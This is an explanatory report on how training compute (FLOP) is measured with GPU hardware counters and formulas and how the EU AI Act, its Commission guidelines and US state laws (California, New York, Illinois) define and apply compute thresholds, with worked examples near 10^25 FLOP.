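GPUs have built-in counters that record the instructions they execute, including those from custom kernels. Nsight Compute reads these counters on NVIDIA's chips. According to NVIDIA's *Kernel Profiling Guide*, the tool's instruction statistics cover the low-level machine instructions that a kernel executed. Nsight Compute is therefore the only tool in the first table that can check a formula against the hardware.

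For a GPU's ordinary cores, the conversion from instructions to FLOP is a weighted sum, as NVIDIA's *Achieved FLOPs* explains, with the usual weight of two for a fused multiply-add:

FLOP = 2 × fused multiply-adds + multiplications + additions.

*Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small computers, uses this formula and multiplies the count of tensor-core instructions by 2,048. That factor is right for an instruction that multiplies a 16 × 8 block by an 8 × 8 block. A common instruction for 16-bit arithmetic multiplies a 16 × 16 block by a 16 × 8 block, which takes 4,096 FLOP, so a factor of 2,048 would count only half of its operations. Newer versions of Nsight Compute have counters that can report tensor-core operations directly. A user of version 2025.2.1 could not find them, but a reply in *Tensor Core Flops* shows them in version 2025.3.

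Hardware counters can measure padding exactly. For the product of a single row of 5,120 numbers and a 5,120 by 6,912 matrix, the formula gives 71 million FLOP, but Nsight Compute reports 4.5 billion on an A100, 64 times as many. The kernel does the work for 64 rows even though only one contains data, and the reading is the same for 2, 16 or 64 rows. At 128 rows, cuBLAS uses a different kernel, which executes 50% more FLOP than the formula gives. Training usually involves thousands of rows, so the waste is much smaller, except in experts that receive few tokens.

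The counters can't show which operations were useful. They count multiplications by masked weights and the operations in a repeated forward pass like any others. Some counters even include instructions that did no work. AMD's *Pipeline metrics* explains that AMD's instruction counts include instructions issued with all the GPU's parallel lanes switched off.

Some Instinct GPUs lack FLOP counters, according to AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*. *Pagoda* had a similar problem with NVIDIA's small Jetson computers, so it checked its formulas on an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU. It argues that a network's FLOP don't depend on the hardware. This is true of a theoretical count, but an executed count sometimes does depend on the hardware, as with attention kernels on the B200 and B300. A test on another chip can therefore support a formula, but it doesn't show how many operations the original chip executed.

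It can also be hard to tell which part of the model an instruction belongs to. NVIDIA's timeline tool, Nsight Systems, lists kernels under internal names such as `cutlass_80_simt_sgemm_128x32_tn`, which don't identify the PyTorch operation that launched them. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) presents a tool that assigns each kernel, including fused kernels, to a PyTorch operation. The tool first matches Nsight Compute's readings to the timeline by the order in which the kernels ran. One operation can involve several kernels. *TileBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming languages for GPU kernels, includes an attention operation with five kernel launches and assigns the readings to the operation's separate stages.

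### Measuring a long training run

Measuring every kernel in a long run would take too long. A GPU can record only a limited number of counters at once, so Nsight Compute often runs the same kernel several times and restores the memory between runs. If this made every kernel take ten times as long, Beam's 21.9 days of pretraining would become 219. Profiling also changes the running time of individual kernels. *TileBench* uses 220 Nsight Compute profiles to explain differences in performance, but takes its timings from another tool.

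FlopCounterMode adds much less overhead but is still too slow to leave on. The original version added 30 to 40 microseconds per operation, so a training step with 10,000 operations would take 0.3 to 0.4 seconds longer.

A training run repeats the same operations many thousands of times, so if the array sizes stay the same, a developer can count one step and multiply by the number of steps. If text lengths or the number of tokens per expert vary, the developer needs to sample more steps, including some from each phase of training. *Pagoda* measured 20 batches of each workload, partly to reduce the effect of the first batches, which are not typical. For a legal declaration, the reviewer should choose the steps, because a developer could pick ones with little padding or recomputation.

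### What a reviewer needs

To check the count for a custom kernel, a reviewer needs its formula, the array sizes, the number of calls and a hardware measurement from a sample. The next table shows what these could look like for the expert kernel in the DeepSeek-V3 example. It assumes batches of 32,768 tokens and, for simplicity, that one GPU holds all the experts in a layer.

| Item | Entry for the expert kernel |
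|---|---|
| Forward formula | 2 × visits × 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 |
| Array sizes | 32,768 tokens × 8 experts = 262,144 visits |
| Forward FLOP per call | 2.31 × 10^13 |
| Backward FLOP per call | 4.62 × 10^13, without recomputation |
| Number of calls | 2.6 × 10^10 forward and the same number backward |
| Total | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Expected hardware reading, forward | About 2.45 × 10^13 per call |

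The hardware reading should be about 6% above the formula's count because the kernel works in tiles of 128 rows. Each expert's last tile is half empty on average, which adds about 64 rows for each of the 256 experts, or about 16,384 in all.

A reading close to 2.45 × 10^13 would support the formula. A reading of 4.9 × 10^13 would suggest that the kernel performs the products twice or that the formula leaves out half of them. The reviewer would need the source code to tell which, because the counters would read the same in both cases.

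The developer should also list every operation that the tool counted as zero, with the number of times it ran. Most entries would be harmless, such as copies and type conversions. A reviewer could measure the slowest of the others with Nsight Compute and would quickly see whether any was a matrix product.

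## How laws and guidelines define the count

Neither the European Commission's guidelines nor California's law on frontier models mentions a list like this. The EU legally defines a floating-point operation and has an annex on how to estimate a total. California, New York and Illinois set a threshold of 10^26 operations but give few instructions for counting towards it.

### The definition in the AI Act

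The count in the AI Act rests on three provisions:

- Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 3* page.
- Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, still has this number.
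- Recital 111 explains which computation is cumulative. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of activities meant to make a model more capable before deployment.

The literal wording of these provisions comes closest to a count of executed operations. The definition covers 4-bit and 32-bit numbers alike and has no exception for repeated operations or multiplications by zero. Recomputing activations is also computation used for training, so without the Commission's guidelines, a developer would probably have to include it.

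The guidelines aren't binding. They set out how the Commission reads the Act and will enforce it, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A copied number

Under Article 3(67) of the EU AI Act, an assignment involving a floating-point number counts as an operation. An assignment stores a value under a name, as in `y = x`. If x is a floating-point number, this line counts as one operation under the Act, though engineers would count it as zero.

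Counting simple copies barely changes a total. Saving a checkpoint of Beam's 501 billion parameters would count as 5.0 × 10^11 operations, fewer than training the model on four tokens. Counting assignments in matrix products matters more, because a program that multiplies matrices also stores the results. The 2 by 3 and 3 by 2 matrices from the first section show how much the total depends on which assignments count.

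| Assignments that count | Formula | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | mn(2k − 1) | 20 |
| Storing each finished entry | 2mnk | 24 |
| Storing the running sum after every multiply-add | 3mnk | 36 |

The second row happens to match the engineers' shortcut, so the shortcut fits the legal definition better than a strict count of the arithmetic does. The count in the third row would raise 6PD to 9PD, and a run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.05 × 10^25. Article 3(67) doesn't rule out that count, but it would be hard to apply to tensor cores, which add up many products inside the circuit before storing anything.

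The Commission's guidelines make the third reading implausible. They give 6PD as an approximation for large dense language models, and the Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%. If every running sum counted, the true total would be 50% above 6PD, which would put the approximation outside that margin.

### A training step in integers

If a GPU used integer arithmetic for all three matrix products of a training step and for the weight update, the step would involve zero floating-point operations on an ordinary reading of Article 3(67). A model trained entirely this way would stay below the 10^25 threshold regardless of the number of steps.

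A lawyer could try to argue the opposite from the rest of the definition, which describes floating-point numbers as a subset of the real numbers that computers typically store as an integer scaled by a power of a fixed base. The whole number 5 belongs to that subset, whatever format the chip uses to store it. But this argument is too broad, since it would also cover the integers that a GPU uses for memory addresses.

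Integer training still involves some floating-point arithmetic, because most methods multiply each result by a scaling factor. Multiplying 1,000 tokens by a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix in the forward pass takes 3.4 × 10^10 integer operations and 4.1 million floating-point multiplications. A literal count of floating-point operations would be about one eight-thousandth of the usual count.

Under the guidelines, the treatment of INT8 operations depends on the method. 6PD gives the same total for INT8 as for BF16. The hardware-based method is less clear, because it uses a peak rate in FLOP per second, and chip makers state INT8 speeds in operations per second. The annex's general rule, to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, supports counting integer operations. A developer could still argue in court that guidelines can't widen a definition in the Act. Even if the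 developer won, the Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b), which depends on capabilities and impact and doesn't require a minimum number of operations.

### Two meanings of training compute

The annex gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model is one, it is the cumulative amount, which also includes compute used for work such as generating training data.

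A developer might use 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model and 3 × 10^22 to generate private data for it. Only the training compute counts towards the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, so the model stays below it. If both amounts were a hundred times larger, both would count towards the systemic-risk threshold, and their total of 1.2 × 10^25 would exceed it.

The European Commission gives these examples for the cumulative amount:

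| Activity | Included? |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly contributes to parameter updates, such as pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
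| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work | Not required |
| Research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them | Not required |
| Training the parent (teacher) model for distillation | Not required |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning | Not required |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Not required |

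The last six rows are optional exclusions. Under the annex, such compute "need not be included", so two developers with identical runs and full recomputation could report different totals, one 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.2 × 10^25, and both would be following the guidelines.

The annex applies these exclusions only to the cumulative amount. For the 10^23 threshold, one could argue that recomputed activations directly contribute to parameter updates, because the backward pass uses them. Model A from the guidelines would then exceed the threshold if its developer had used full recomputation. The Commission can't have intended this, since it meant the cumulative amount to be the broader of the two. It could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that applies the exclusions to both.

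Generating samples that are later discarded can take more compute than training. If a model with 37 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best trillion, generation takes 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the selected tokens takes 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. All of the generation compute counts if the data stays private. The developer doesn't have to count any of this compute if it abandons the project as a failed experiment.

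The exclusion for distillation mentions only the compute used to train the parent model. Running the parent to guide the student contributes to the student's capabilities, so under the general rule it should count. In the earlier example with a 27-billion-parameter teacher, running the teacher takes nine tenths of the computation. Similarly, the annex excludes the compute used to train reward models but doesn't mention running them.

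When a model is built from other models, the annex includes the training compute of the combined weights, whether the models were averaged or combined as experts. This is more consistent than the approach of Erben and colleagues, who treat the two cases differently. Under the annex, the ten models in the earlier example, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, count as 9 × 10^25 FLOP in either case.

People disagree about which activities to include, separately from how to count an operation. Erben and colleagues would leave out the generation of reusable synthetic data, because they don't want to treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. The Commission includes it unless the data is publicly accessible. Casper and colleagues would include all of it, along with the training of teacher models. People who apply the 2mnk formula in exactly the same way can therefore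 still report very different totals, and a better counting tool won't resolve the disagreement over what to include.

### Methods and the 30% margin

Developers may use any method that meets the accuracy requirement. The annex describes two, the hardware-based method and one based on the model's architecture, and requires equal counting at every floating-point precision for both. For architectures that 6PD doesn't fit, it gives a more general formula:

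C = number of full passes × operations per full pass,

where a full pass is one forward and one backward pass.

The annex doesn't mention sparse models, but its general formula offers some guidance because it refers to operations *performed*. In a mixture-of-experts model, idle experts perform no operations, which suggests counting only the active parameters. With unstructured sparsity, a GPU that multiplies by masked weights still performs those operations, so the same wording suggests including them. Erben and colleagues would count only the non-zero parameters in that case.

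The annex has no formula for fine-tuning with frozen weights, where the developer trains only some of the parameters. A frozen weight needs no correction, which removes one of the three matrix products and leaves 4 FLOP per token instead of 6. Erben and colleagues write this as

C = (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D.

The formula works if "active" means trainable. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one billion of them trainable, it gives 42 billion FLOP per token, while the 6PD rule gives 60 billion. But the same annex also uses "active" to mean the parameters that a sparse model uses on each token. With that meaning, the formula would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 instead of 3.3 × 10^24.

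How frozen weights are counted can affect whether a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the 10-billion-parameter model took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and another company fine-tunes it on 2 trillion tokens. The modification uses 40% of the original compute by 6PD, but 28% when the frozen weights are counted correctly.

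The 30% margin applies to the reported estimate, so a developer that reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP is claiming that the true total lies between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, the reported estimate determines whether a developer has reached the threshold. This developer is below it but still has to monitor its use of compute. If the true total is 10^25 FLOP, a developer could report anything from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, and the highest of these figures is nearly twice the lowest.

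The margin is wide enough for many of the shortcuts discussed so far, but not for all of them:

| Shortcut | True total compared with the estimate | Within 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD without attention, Llama 3.1 405B | +7% | Yes |
| 6PD without attention, same model, all texts of 131,072 tokens | +67% | No |
| Assuming 50% utilisation when the true figure is 39%, as for DeepSeek-V3 | −22% | Yes |
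| Assuming 50% utilisation when the true figure is 18%, as for Beam | −64% | No |
| Counting tool without a formula for the expert kernel, DeepSeek-V3 example | +120% | No |

For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, the error from leaving out attention reaches the margin at about 59,000 tokens per text. At 100,000 tokens, the length above which Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula, the true total is 51% above 6PD. The Commission's examples assume 50% utilisation, which stays within the margin only if the true figure is between 35% and 65%.

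The Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. The margin covers uncertainty about a quantity, and a developer shouldn't use it to justify defining that quantity differently. The annex doesn't draw this distinction, but it requires developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which should at least show a reviewer which definition they used.

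Erben and colleagues suggest more specific records: the hardware used in each phase, the measured utilisation, the length of training, the number of parameters and how the model activates them. Their list doesn't include formulas for custom kernels or the operations that a tool counted as zero, and the annex doesn't mention kernels. A developer whose tool misses half the arithmetic would breach the accuracy requirement, but a reviewer might not find out from the documents the annex requires.

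### The American laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) became law in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

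The law doesn't define an operation or specify an estimation method, and it has no rules on precision, recomputation, sparsity, custom kernels or error. Including integers closes the gap in the EU definition, but read literally, it also brings in the integer arithmetic for memory addresses and loops. A court would have reason to reject that reading, because the law is to be construed liberally in line with its purposes, one of which is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Counting address arithmetic would push some of them over the threshold without their models being any more capable.

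Under the law, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model can probably produce a frontier model without being a frontier *developer*. Suppose a small company uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune an open model that was trained with 2 × 10^26. The result is a frontier model because the original run counts. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and this company used far less than 10^26 operations. The EU's one-third rule leads to a similar result. It is easier to find in the text but harder to apply, because the company has to know or estimate the original total.

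New York changed the wording of its RAISE Act within months. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a note on the original act by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the unit as "computational operations" and explains it as FLOP. Taken literally, the phrase is broader than either integer or floating-point arithmetic and could include comparisons and copies. Under a separate test for distillation, the original act counted a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million on distilling it from one. Spending is a crude measure, but it covers a case in which the smaller model's own operation count is a poor guide to where its abilities came from.

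New York's amended RAISE Act still defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations, now "integer or floating-point" as in California, according to the bill text published by the New York State Senate. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same interpretation. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), which says the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, misleadingly describes it as a shift from a compute-based to a revenue-based threshold. These laws use revenue to identify the large developers that have heavier duties.

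Illinois followed this summer with SB 315. The version in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same unit and number, and so does the enacted law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states use a phrase from the revoked Executive Order 14110, which left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. California and New York settled this by counting later training together with the original run, but they adopted the order's unit without explaining it.

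### The texts compared

In this table, "no rule" means the text doesn't address the point. For New York, Illinois and the executive order, the entries describe the provision that sets the threshold.

| Text | Integers | Precision | Recomputation | Sparsity | Custom kernels | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Outside the definition on an ordinary reading | No distinction between floating-point formats | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
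| European Commission's guidelines | No explicit rule | All floating-point precisions count equally | Need not count if done to save memory | No rule; 6PD only for dense models | No rule | 30% of the reported estimate |
| California, SB 53 | Count | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Count | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Count | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
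| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Counted | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

Operations that a law doesn't mention may still count toward its threshold. The American wording refers to models "trained using" a number of operations, and a GPU performs recomputed and masked operations during training just as it does any others. A cautious developer would therefore start from the total number of operations executed. Another could follow the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations, which exclude recomputation, and California's law forbids neither approach.

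The Commission can fill many of the gaps in the European rules itself by revising the guidelines, which it has promised to do when practical experience makes it necessary. Under Article 51(3), it must also adjust the threshold when needed to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. That power covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators but not the definition in Article 3, so adding integers to the definition would require amending the Act.

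California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the Legislature should update the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The parameter formula does well on the first two criteria. Chip-hours do better on the third, because a cloud provider can confirm them. The department could satisfy all three by recommending a parameter formula that includes rules for attention and sparse models, along with a check against chip-hours.

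## When the counting rule decides whether a threshold is crossed

The difference between two counts has no legal effect if both are on the same side of a threshold. As an example close to a threshold, suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters, 100 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens. The model has 80 layers and a width of 10,240, and each training text is 8,192 tokens long. The company uses full activation recomputation, and its chips reach an MFU of 40%.

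| Counting rule | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tool without a formula for the expert kernel | 4.0 × 10^24 | No |
| 6PD with active parameters | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| 6PD with active parameters, plus attention between visible pairs | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| 6PD with active parameters, plus attention between all pairs | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Chip-hours, assuming 50% utilisation | 1.125 × 10^25 | Yes |
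| Executed operations, with full recomputation but without attention | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 6PD with total parameters | 5.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

(The first row assumes that the experts hold the same share of the active parameters as in DeepSeek-V3.)

The first row is plainly wrong because it omits half the arithmetic, and the last because it includes experts that were idle. A competent engineer might produce any of the other five figures, and they fall on both sides of the threshold.

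### Which total the guidelines support

The European Commission's guidelines support a total of either 9.0 × 10^24 or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Their general formula leaves out idle experts, and counting recomputation is optional. The higher figure is the better estimate because it includes attention between visible tokens, which contributes to what the model can do. The lower figure is still acceptable because it is well within the permitted 30% margin.

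Around 9.0 × 10^24, that margin runs from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, which falls on both sides of the threshold, so it can't be used to decide which side the model is on. The developer can still choose to include recomputation and accept the extra duties.

It is harder to judge how much computation will follow pretraining. An estimate of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP leaves only 4 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold, enough to train on about 670 billion more tokens or to generate 2 trillion tokens of private training data. If reinforcement learning took as large a share of the computation as it did for Beam, the model would cross the threshold whether or not the developer counted attention and recomputation.

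The developer also has to decide how sure it needs to be. Under the guidelines, providers must notify the Commission if their estimate meets the threshold, and otherwise monitor their compute. But the guidelines also mention notification when a provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet it. The guidelines don't specify a distribution for the 30% margin, but if it represents two standard deviations of a normal distribution, an estimate of 9.6 × 10^24 leaves a 39% chance that the true total is above 10^25. The developer wouldn't have to notify the Commission under the first test, but a cautious lawyer might recommend it under the second.

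### What follows from crossing 10^25

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Under the guidelines, the provider should first estimate compute before pretraining starts, because companies reserve the hardware in advance. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give notice in the last two weeks before training, when they have settled the configuration and committed the chips.

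The notification has to describe the method and give the total to two significant figures. The presumption applies only above 10^25, so a total of 1.02 × 10^25 crosses the threshold, but rounding it to 1.0 × 10^25 hides this.

The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. These duties last for the model's whole life. An open-source developer also loses its exemptions from some documentation duties and, if based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there.

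A provider can argue in its notification that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the FLOP total. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission treats safety measures as a response to the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

The counting rule matters again at this stage because the Commission considers how far the total exceeds the threshold, as well as the model's benchmark results. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that two publicly available models had passed 10^26 FLOP by April 2025. A developer reporting 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore argue that its model is far from the most advanced, but the argument is weaker if a different counting rule puts the same model at 5.4 × 10^25.

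If a provider fails to notify because it used the wrong count, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so the provider may already have been in breach for months. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million.

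The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In late August 2026 the Commission sent requests for information, and it is now reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests concern safety and security measures and don't imply that any of the companies broke the law.

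### When another company modifies the model

A company's duties can also depend on someone else's count. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification, unless the original model posed systemic risk.

Suppose another company trains the example model on 6 trillion more tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP by 6PD.

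| Count used for the original model | Total FLOP | Modification as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD with active parameters | 9.0 × 10^24 | 40% |
| Executed operations | 1.2 × 10^25 | 30% |
| 6PD with total parameters | 5.4 × 10^25 | 7% |

The company becomes a provider only in the first case. The second row is misleading because the original developer's count includes recomputation and the company's does not. If the company also used full recomputation, its executed count would be 4.8 × 10^24, and the share would again be 40%. A modifier therefore needs to know both the original developer's total and how the developer counted it.

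Many developers don't publish enough information to calculate a model's training total. If a modifier doesn't know the original model's total and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

The fallback can determine whether a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider. Fine-tuning the example model on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.3% of the original 9.0 × 10^24. This is far below the limit of 3.0 × 10^24 that applies if the company knows the original total. If the company doesn't know the total, the fallback limit is 3.3 × 10^22, and it becomes a provider. If the original developer had counted recomputation and notified the Commission, the fallback would have been 100 times higher, at 3.3 × 10^24, and the company would not have become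 a provider even without knowing the total.

The rule also seems to leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If another company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to the example model, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the added training is only 22% of the original compute, so the company doesn't become a provider under the indicative test. The original developer is responsible only for changes that it makes or commissions. Apparently, neither would have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities.

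### Does a factor of two matter?

One reply, in line with Heim and Koessler's view of counting details, is that factors of two don't matter while the largest training runs grow so fast. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year, which means training compute doubles in five to six months. A frontier developer that stays below a threshold because of a factor of two will therefore probably cross it with its next model.

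The number of models close enough to a threshold for the counting rule to matter depends on how models are distributed by training compute. Kumar and Manning found that in 2023 about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, and 8.6% into models in the next order of magnitude down. Each order of magnitude thus received about a tenth as much compute as the one above it, but its models also used about a tenth as much each, so the number of models in each order of magnitude was about the same.

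The same pattern holds within an order of magnitude, where models are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. If we take 15 for every order of magnitude, then about

15 × log₁₀(f)

models a year are close enough to a threshold that multiplying their totals by f would take them across it.

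| Difference between two counts | Models affected per year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 |
| One third, as with full recomputation | 1.9 |
| Factor of 2 | 4.5 |
| Factor of 6, as with total parameters in the example | 12 |

These numbers are probably too low. Epoch AI's database of notable models, which Kumar and Manning used, is less complete for models well below the frontier, and 10^25 FLOP is now well below it. On the other hand, not every model reaches the EU market.

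The estimate partly supports both sides. If the largest run were 100 times the threshold, about 30 new models a year would exceed the threshold, and only four or five of them would be within a factor of two of it. A regulator that mainly wants to find the most powerful models can tolerate errors in classifying those few. But as the largest runs grow, the number of models near the threshold stays about the same. The largest laboratories will be far above it, so the models near it will increasingly come from smaller companies, which are the least able to afford a dispute over counting.

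The regulator's workload depends much more on growth in the number of models above the threshold than on counting rules. Kumar and Manning start from about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and expect between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates up to August 2026 range much more widely, from 25 to 2,007.

For anyone outside the company that trained a model, missing information is also a bigger problem than counting rules. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, published when the guidelines came out, reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level and another 126 that might have passed it. An agreed formula would not settle those 126 cases if outsiders did not know what numbers to put into it.

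### A dispute over DeepSeek-V3

Casper and colleagues have disputed the total for DeepSeek-V3, although in dollars rather than operations. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues argue that the true cost was much higher because this figure leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model from which DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its abilities.

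The correction might be modest in FLOP. In an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, a close relative of R1, took a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. That base model was the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, so its pretraining compute is already in the total. Adding a fifth would raise DeepSeek-V3's total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the EU's threshold. Other work on R1 could add more, but DeepSeek did not report R1's development costs. In any case, the Commission's guidelines would let DeepSeek leave out the teacher's training.

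### Remedies and their costs

Casper and colleagues' remedy is to count all the compute a developer spends on a project. The example model's total would then be at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had also spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments and abandoned runs, the total would be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A total counted this way is easier to compare with cloud bills and hardware records.

The main drawback is that a developer can't know the total in advance, because it doesn't know how many attempts will fail. This makes a duty to notify before training hard to meet. Some research also serves several models, and Casper and colleagues accept that such cases will remain ambiguous. Counting more work would also push more models over the 10^25 threshold unless lawmakers raised it.

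The proposed rule has two exemptions. The first is for models and data that others have made freely available. To prevent a developer from publishing a half-finished model just to exempt it, the proposal would still count anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. The second is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests.

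Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it can also improve a model's capabilities and the two effects are hard to separate. Casper and colleagues see the same problem and would require an auditable justification. Counting all training, whatever its purpose, would be simpler. An exemption would make more sense for safety tests, which don't change the model, and the Commission's guidelines already let developers exclude them.

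A fixed formula has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In the example, the regulator could specify 6 FLOP per active parameter per token plus attention between visible pairs, which gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Every developer could calculate this before training, and two developers with the same model and data would get the same result. The drawback is that the Commission would have to add a formula to its guidelines for each important new architecture.

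Averaging two methods, as Erben and colleagues propose, takes little extra work once a developer has both estimates, but the average can be less accurate than the better of the two. In the example, 6PD gives 9.0 × 10^24, and chip-hours with an assumed utilisation of 50% give 1.125 × 10^25, which is too high only because the true utilisation was 40%. The geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The harmonic mean, which they recommend in their annex, is exactly 10^25 and therefore not above it. The developer's duties would then depend on the choice of average. Using the measured utilisation would make the two estimates agree.

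The Frontier Model Forum would allow any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as leaving out embeddings, normalisation and the routers of mixture-of-experts models. This would save developers a lot of tedious counting, and by the estimate above it would change the classification of only about one model every three years. The Forum's limit is also stricter than the Commission's margin. Attention makes up 6.25% of the example's 9.6 × 10^24, so the developer would have to include it under the Forum's rule but not under the Commission's.

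A developer can use the 5% rule only if it knows roughly how large the omitted items are. Published formulas for custom kernels would help developers estimate this. In the first row of the opening table, a single missing formula lowers the total by more than half. Most of a transformer's arithmetic is in a few kinds of kernel, so documenting those takes far less work than documenting every operation. Developers who object that the formulas reveal details of their design could give them to the Commission alone, which has to keep trade secrets confidential.

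A regulator would not need these formulas for every model. It could ask for full documentation only when the first estimate was between half and twice the threshold, which by the earlier estimate would be about nine models a year. For models far above or far below the threshold, the documents would not change the developer's duties. The first estimate would still need to be checked against chip-hours, because a missing formula could make it far too low.

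This combination of a fixed formula, kernel formulas for close cases and a check against chip-hours seems better than an average or a count of everything. It gives the developer an answer before training and limits the paperwork to cases where the answer could change. Fixing the rules in advance also makes it harder to deliberately understate the total. The main weakness of this method is that it can leave out a teacher model's compute, which would need a separate rule.

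Casper and colleagues also suggest a separate threshold for money. Data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. A developer that switched to human-written data to lower its compute total would therefore spend more money, and one that switched the other way would use more compute. Developers would have to keep a second set of accounts, though, and people would also disagree about what to include in it.

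### Counting compute or testing capabilities

An exact count is of limited use if it measures the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues say compute thresholds are technically difficult to get right, citing the AI researcher Sara Hooker's work on their limits. A more specific objection, in Epoch AI's essay, is that a FLOP in one phase of training can improve a model much more than a FLOP in another.

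The essay's main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI probably built o1 by giving GPT-4o additional training in reasoning, using less than 10% of the original pretraining compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. The link between the two models and the compute figure are both the essay's best guesses. o1 also used more computation on each answer, so the additional training doesn't explain the whole gain.

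Full recomputation adds a third to the total without changing the resulting model, whereas reasoning training may change the model a great deal while adding less than a tenth. Even a perfect count would not reflect this difference, because every operation counts equally toward the total.

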